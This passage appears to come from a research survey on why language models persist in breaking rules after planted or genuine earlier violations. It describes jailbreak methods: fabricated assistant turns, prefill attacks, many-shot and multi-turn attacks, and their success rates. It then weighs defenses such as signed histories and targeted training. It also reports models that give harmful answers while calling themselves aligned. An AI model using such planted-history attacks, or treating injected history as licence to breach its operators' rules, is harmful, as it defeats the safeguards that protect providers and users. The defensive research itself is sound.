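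Researchers could apply the same method to planted turns. If capping reduced persistence, a shift away from the Assistant would be part of the cause. They would also have to cap the neutral condition, since capping might make the model more careful regardless of the earlier turns. A null result would be less informative, because an assistant can become indiscreet about recipes while staying polite, helpful and close to the Assistant end of the axis.

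### When behavior and self-description disagree

An agent's normal behavior can return without the character that used to produce it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software included the instructions describing Paul only when a session started, so later turns kept the conversation history but not those instructions.

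None of 20 sessions failed when the software sent the instructions on every turn. When it sent them only once and automated status checks followed, 37 of 40 failed, for instance by treating a message to Paul as meant for someone else. Ordinary conversation resumed in 13 of the 37 after the user objected. Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had recovered, including some from a larger repeat of the experiment, who was speaking. One of 18 answered as Paul and the other 17 as Claude, while all 17 agents that still had the instructions answered as Paul. The resumed conversation had shown no sign of this *latent identity reversion*.

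These figures use a scoring rule set after the coders had disagreed, but the original rule gave a similar split of 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The study covers only one model and one software setup. Even so, it gives reason not to infer an assistant's character from its behavior alone, since an assistant may go back to keeping secrets without having returned to its default character, or leak again without having left it.

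Asking a model whether it is misaligned doesn't settle whether its conduct has changed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad answer, and had each version choose whether it better fitted the description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when these three answered each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to many of the questions: 65% for the version trained on insecure code, 97% for security advice and 92% for legal advice. A test of how widely a model's conduct has changed should therefore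 report conduct and self-description separately.

### A breadth test on harmless rules

In the restaurant example, the system message still protects the miso and the tamarind, but it now also limits replies to 60 words and requires English. The first reply is either a planted leak of the miso or a neutral turn. Both are in English and about 40 words long, so neither breaks the new rules. The experimenter then runs each of five tests in its own copy of the conversation.

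- **Other secret:** The customer asks about the dipping sauce.
- **Reply length:** The customer asks how ramen differs from udon, which tempts the assistant to write at length, but doesn't ask for a long answer.
- **Language:** The customer writes in Spanish and asks for a reply in Spanish.
- **Flattery:** The customer proudly plans to boil the noodles for 40 minutes. No rule applies, and there is nothing to refuse.
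- **Own habits:** The customer asks how closely the assistant usually follows the restaurant's instructions.

As before, the experimenter has to choose a character in advance. A careless assistant would ignore the word limit without any encouragement. An assistant too eager to please would switch to Spanish and praise the customer's cooking, but would have no reason to write at length. The table shows how the results should differ from those after a neutral turn, and includes a general drop in refusals as a further possibility.

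| Explanation | Other secret | Reply length | Language | Flattery | Own habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | More leaks | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Consistency | More leaks, if the planted reply implied a general willingness to share | No change | No change | No change | May admit to sharing secrets |
| Misplaced trust | Little or no change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
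| General drop in refusals | More leaks | No change | More Spanish | No change | No change |
| Careless character | More leaks | More long replies | More Spanish | No change | Describes itself as lax |
| Eager-to-please character | More leaks | No change | More Spanish | More praise | Describes itself as accommodating |

An increase in long replies would be the strongest sign of a careless character, because the customer didn't ask for them and the transcript contains none. An increase only in the use of Spanish would be ambiguous, since an eager assistant and one that merely refuses less would both use it when asked. The flattery test distinguishes between those two. If only the leaks increase, copying is the simplest explanation, though a narrow trait, such as being bad at keeping secrets, would produce the same result.

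When asked about its habits, an honest assistant might call itself lax just because it appears to be responsible for the leak in the transcript. To check for this, the experimenter can paste the transcript into a new conversation and ask how closely the assistant in it follows instructions. If the answers match, the self-description adds nothing to what any reader could infer from the transcript.

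The tests must also be sensitive enough to detect a change of character. To check this, one condition can use a system message that describes the assistant as careless about house rules, followed by a neutral first reply. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check and found that describing a reckless persona, without examples, produced misaligned replies 69% of the time in the finance version. If even a direct description doesn't lengthen the replies, a null result after the planted leak is only weak evidence that the leak didn't change the assistant's character.

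A planted violation is likely to affect unrelated rules less than rules of the same kind, so detecting the effect takes larger samples. Suppose the assistant exceeds the word limit in 10% of conversations after a neutral turn and 13% after a planted leak. With 400 restaurants per condition, the margin of error on that 3-point difference, calculated as before for independent groups, is about 4 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take nearly 2,000 restaurants per condition, although pairing the conversations by restaurant would help. Running five tests also raises the chance of a false alarm, so the experimenter should name the main test beforehand. Running the tests after genuine leaks too would show whether a model's own violations spread further than planted ones.

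An experimenter who can retrain the model can give a character a known habit instead of guessing what else the character would do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about people who give help. In one version, the helpful characters talk about bees whenever they are told not to do something, while the dismissive ones talk about crows. In ordinary chats after training of this kind, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A system message that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference.

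A planted turn could replace that system message. The experimenter would plant a dismissive reply that doesn't mention crows, have the user say "don't", and count how often crows come up. The conversation would contain no earlier mention of crows for the model to copy or stay consistent with, so an increase in mentions would suggest that the planted reply had evoked the dismissive character. The model might still have learned to connect curt phrases with crows directly, so the planted reply should be dismissive in words that the training stories never used.

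## What training and service design do to the effect

A provider can keep planted turns out of the model's input, or it can train or instruct the model to respond to them differently. Keeping them out reveals little about why violations persist, because under all four accounts a message that never reaches the model has no effect. Changing the model's response is more informative because the accounts differ on what a model would have to learn to stop committing violations.

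### Histories that the caller can't rewrite

Microsoft proposes two defenses against its Context Compliance Attack. The provider can keep the conversation on its own server, which is why Microsoft considers Copilot and ChatGPT safe from the attack. Alternatively, it can leave the conversation with the caller and sign it. To sign a message, the server computes a short code from the text and a secret key, and sends the code with the message. When the text comes back, the server computes the code again, and the two codes won't match if anyone has changed a word. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for an invented message.

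The code has to cover the message and everything before it. Otherwise, someone could copy a reply in which the model named miso when no rule forbade it into a conversation where the rule applies, and the reply would pass as genuine. Microsoft adds that signatures can't fully protect open models unless developers redesign the model's input to include them, because whoever runs the model controls its whole input.

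Neither defense affects genuine violations. If a customer persuades the assistant to name miso, the server stores or signs that reply like any other. In the example with 400 restaurants, the assistant would still name tamarind 46% of the time after a genuine violation. The defenses do make the first violation harder to get, because an attacker can no longer write it into the history. If the assistant names miso once in a hundred replies, the attacker needs a hundred attempts on average.

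A caller can also put an invented dialogue inside a user message, which leaves no assistant message to check. A signature check on assistant messages would have blocked the original form of Response Attack, but not the version that Miao and colleagues merged into a single user message, which worked almost as well.

The closest thing to a signed history in a current service protects the model's reasoning but not its visible replies. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on thinking blocks, the encrypted records of reasoning that a developer sends back with each request. The server checks that the system message, the tools and all earlier messages have not changed since the model produced the block. If they have, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, discards the block and continues. In a help article with the same title, Anthropic says the check is meant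 to prevent other companies from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026, on four other models.

Planted turns are still possible under this rule. The server has nothing to compare when a history contains no thinking blocks. Developers may also add a reply from another company's model at the end of a conversation without invalidating Claude's earlier reasoning.

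The rule complicates experiments that edit real conversations. If the experimenter rewrites an early reply and lets the server discard the reasoning that follows, the edited conversation differs from the original in both wording and reasoning. The server's response lists the discarded blocks, so the experimenter can remove the same ones from the unedited version. Replication is also harder because, on several of these models, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. In other accounts, the server drops the block without an error, so a second laboratory replaying a published transcript could wrongly believe it was testing genuine turns with their reasoning intact.

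### Who still accepts prefills

An older Anthropic guide encourages prefills as a powerful technique for fixing the format of a reply or keeping a model in character during role-play. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* now says that both models, like their predecessors, return an error if a request contains a prefill. The company's API guide still permits invented assistant messages earlier in the history.

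The evidence on other providers comes mostly from the security company TrendAI. In *Sockpuppeting* (2026), TrendAI's Kien Do reports that OpenAI's API and Amazon's Bedrock service reject prefills, that Google's Vertex AI accepts them for Gemini but not for Claude Opus, and that common software for running open models accepts them by default. An OpenAI engineer wrote on the company's developer forum that it refuses prefills because prefilling is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". *Sockpuppeting* cites earlier research that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. A prefill supplies those words, but after a planted past turn the model still writes them itself.

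Do also found that Microsoft's Azure service accepted prefills for GPT-4o, where 1.4% of attacks succeeded. But a server can accept a final assistant message and then treat it as complete, adding the closing marker and starting a new reply. If that happened here, the test measured the effect of a planted turn with no user message after it, and the low rate shows little about prefills.

Do recommends stopping prefill attacks by rejecting any request that ends with an assistant message. This check would not catch an earlier planted reply in which the assistant agreed to cooperate, and most of the successful attacks in Do's tests combined such a reply with a prefill. Do gives no results for the planted agreement alone, so its share of the effect is unknown.

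Outside researchers who want to compare planted past turns with prefills on the same model therefore need an older Claude model, a service that still accepts prefills, or an open model on their own machines. They also need to check what their software sends. Agno's *Anthropic Append Trailing User Message* describes a feature of its agent-building library that adds a user message, "continue" by default, whenever a conversation with a recent Claude model ends in an assistant message. The added message would turn an intended prefill into a planted past turn.

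### Training on planted histories

Miao and colleagues suspected that models are vulnerable because their safety training rarely includes conversations in which the assistant has already said something harmful and must now refuse. To test this, they built 1,000 such conversations from 600 harmful requests, half with a planted answer and half with a planted outline. Each conversation had succeeded as an attack on Llama 3 70B, and GPT-4.1 wrote a refusal to end it. They added 2,000 ordinary conversations and trained Llama 3 8B on the mixture. In the attack conversations, the model learned only from the final refusal, so it wasn't trained to produce the planted text.

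The table compares this training with other defenses on the same model. ActorAttack, in the last column, leads the model toward a forbidden request over several turns, and the model writes its own replies. All figures are success rates with up to three attempts.

| Defense | Planted outline | Planted answer | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 92.5% | 78.0% |
| Rewording the input | 73.5% | 85.0% | 54.0% |
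| Adding a protective suffix | 56.0% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 50.5% | 52.0% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 filter | 47.0% | 48.0% | Not reported |
| Training on planted histories | 2.0% | 8.5% | 34.5% |

Scores on school math problems and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge barely changed. Neither test measures whether the trained model now refuses harmless follow-ups to sensitive conversations, the most likely side effect. The experiment also has no comparison model trained on 1,000 refusals with clean histories, so some of the improvement might come from extra training on refusals. The test attacks came from the same procedure as the training examples, which makes them easier to resist.

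In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others contained 8 to 65 planted exchanges in which the assistant insulted the user or answered harmful questions, followed by a correct reply. Half of the planted histories used real role markers, and the other half put the exchanges inside a user's message with made-up labels.

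After 48 planted insults, the original model replied appropriately at most 4% of the time, and the trained model at least 97%. On three sets of harmful questions, two of them from collections not used in training, the rate of appropriate replies rose from 54–79% to 96–99%. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and did about as well as the original on a standard test of conversation. Its style was somewhat worse in long ordinary chats, where one judge model rated the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the trained model's better 22%.

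Anil and colleagues had found that training made a harmful reply less likely at the start (a higher C in their power law) but didn't weaken the effect of further exchanges (α), so an attacker could overcome the training with a longer prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery's training did weaken that effect. More insults no longer made another insult noticeably more likely, and on one set of harmful questions, more violations made the next slightly less likely. On another set, more violations still made the next more likely, but the effect was smaller. They credit the difference from the earlier result to the examples with made-up labels.

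On the character account, raising C is like lowering the prior probability of a rule-breaking assistant, and enough evidence can still outweigh that prior. A flat curve means that the model no longer treats the violations as evidence, perhaps because it has learned that a well-behaved assistant can have violations in its history. The misplaced-trust account explains the flat curve at least as simply, because the training supplies the examples that, on this account, the model lacked. The trained model learned a new task from up to 64 examples as well as the original did. So if violations persist through copying, training can suppress the copying of harmful replies without weakening the general ability to learn from examples.

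Ackerman and Panickssery also replaced the real role markers with made-up labels without any training, as would happen if the service removed real markers from a user's text. The original model then replied appropriately at least 99% of the time on the harmful questions, but only 27% to 46% of the time on the insults. In the 2024 experiments on many-shot jailbreaking, changing the labels had if anything helped the attack. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't follow a dialogue with unfamiliar labels. If so, the result isn't evidence that the model's trust in a turn depends on the assistant's label, because a model that can't recognize the turns also can't learn the pattern in them.

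### Reminders

A reminder changes neither the model nor the history, so it tests whether an instruction can outweigh an earlier violation. A written warning around a many-shot prompt stopped nearly all the attacks, but in Shnaidman's study a warning in the system message rarely undid the effect of a user's pressure. These studies used different models, tasks and wording, so they can't show which kind of reminder works best.

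The effect of a system message's position is worth testing separately. On several recent models, Anthropic lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the top. An experimenter could put the sentence about the secret ingredients at the top in one version and just before the question about the dipping sauce in another. The later message only adds to the history, so it needn't disturb the model's earlier reasoning.

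The reminder must also be added to the neutral condition. Suppose it lowers the rate of naming tamarind from 31% to 10% after a planted violation and from 4% to 1% after a neutral turn. Persistence, the difference between the two rates, then falls from 27 points to 9. Comparing the 10% with the old neutral rate of 4% would give 6 points and overstate the reminder's effect.

The content of the reminder also matters. If the model is only copying, telling it that some assistant messages may come from elsewhere should do little. The reminder should do more if the model is trying to stay consistent, inferring its character from those messages, or trusting them because it thinks they are its own, since it undercuts all three. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a warning of this kind, which made it more resistant to planted choices. The warning also made Opus abandon its own earlier answer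 more often, so some of the gain may have come from general suspicion.

### Whether the cure reaches genuine violations

A model trained to resist planted turns will also resist any genuine violation with exactly the same text and context. Most genuine violations are worded differently, though, and neither training study measured persistence after them. The ActorAttack result comes closest to such a measurement because the target's own replies fill the history. The attack's success rate fell by more than half, but rewording the input or adding a suffix had already brought it down to 54%. The early turns of such an attack may also contain little that breaks a rule, so the trained model may have been refusing a first violation rather than a repeated one.

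One reason to doubt the transfer is that an uncensored model wrote Miao and colleagues' planted answers, so Llama could have learned to refuse after text in that model's voice. In the restaurant example, suppose similar training lowers the rate of naming tamarind after a planted violation from 31% to 6%, while the neutral rate stays at 4%. If the rate after a genuine violation is still 46%, the training has taught the model to react to foreign wording, and the authorship gap has grown from 15 points to 40. If the rate after a genuine violation also falls to about 6%, the model has stopped treating a violation as a precedent, regardless of who wrote it.

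Teaching a model to recognize authorship may not be enough to make it resist planted replies. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop a model from mistaking these replies for its own by adding an internal pattern associated with recognizing its own text. The change either did nothing or disrupted ordinary processing as well. They also marked tokens internally as the user's or the assistant's and trained the model to identify the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly but was no better at refusing after a run of planted violations.

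The side effects of successful training could help distinguish the four accounts, although these predictions are inferences. If the training reduces trust in assistant messages, the model should also question harmless errors in them more readily, such as a wrong running count. If it weakens a drive for consistency, the model should more often drop an earlier choice between dumplings and noodles. If it stops the model from inferring a bad character, a leaked secret should no longer lead to overlong replies, even though the training did not cover length. If it suppresses only one copied pattern, the model's behavior in all these other cases should stay the same.

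The direct test would train three copies of a model on the same correct replies. The replies would follow planted violations for the first copy and the model's own violations for the second. For the third, they would follow histories without violations, to show how much ordinary refusal training achieves. The experimenter would then measure persistence in each copy after both planted and genuine violations, using restaurants that did not appear in any of the training.
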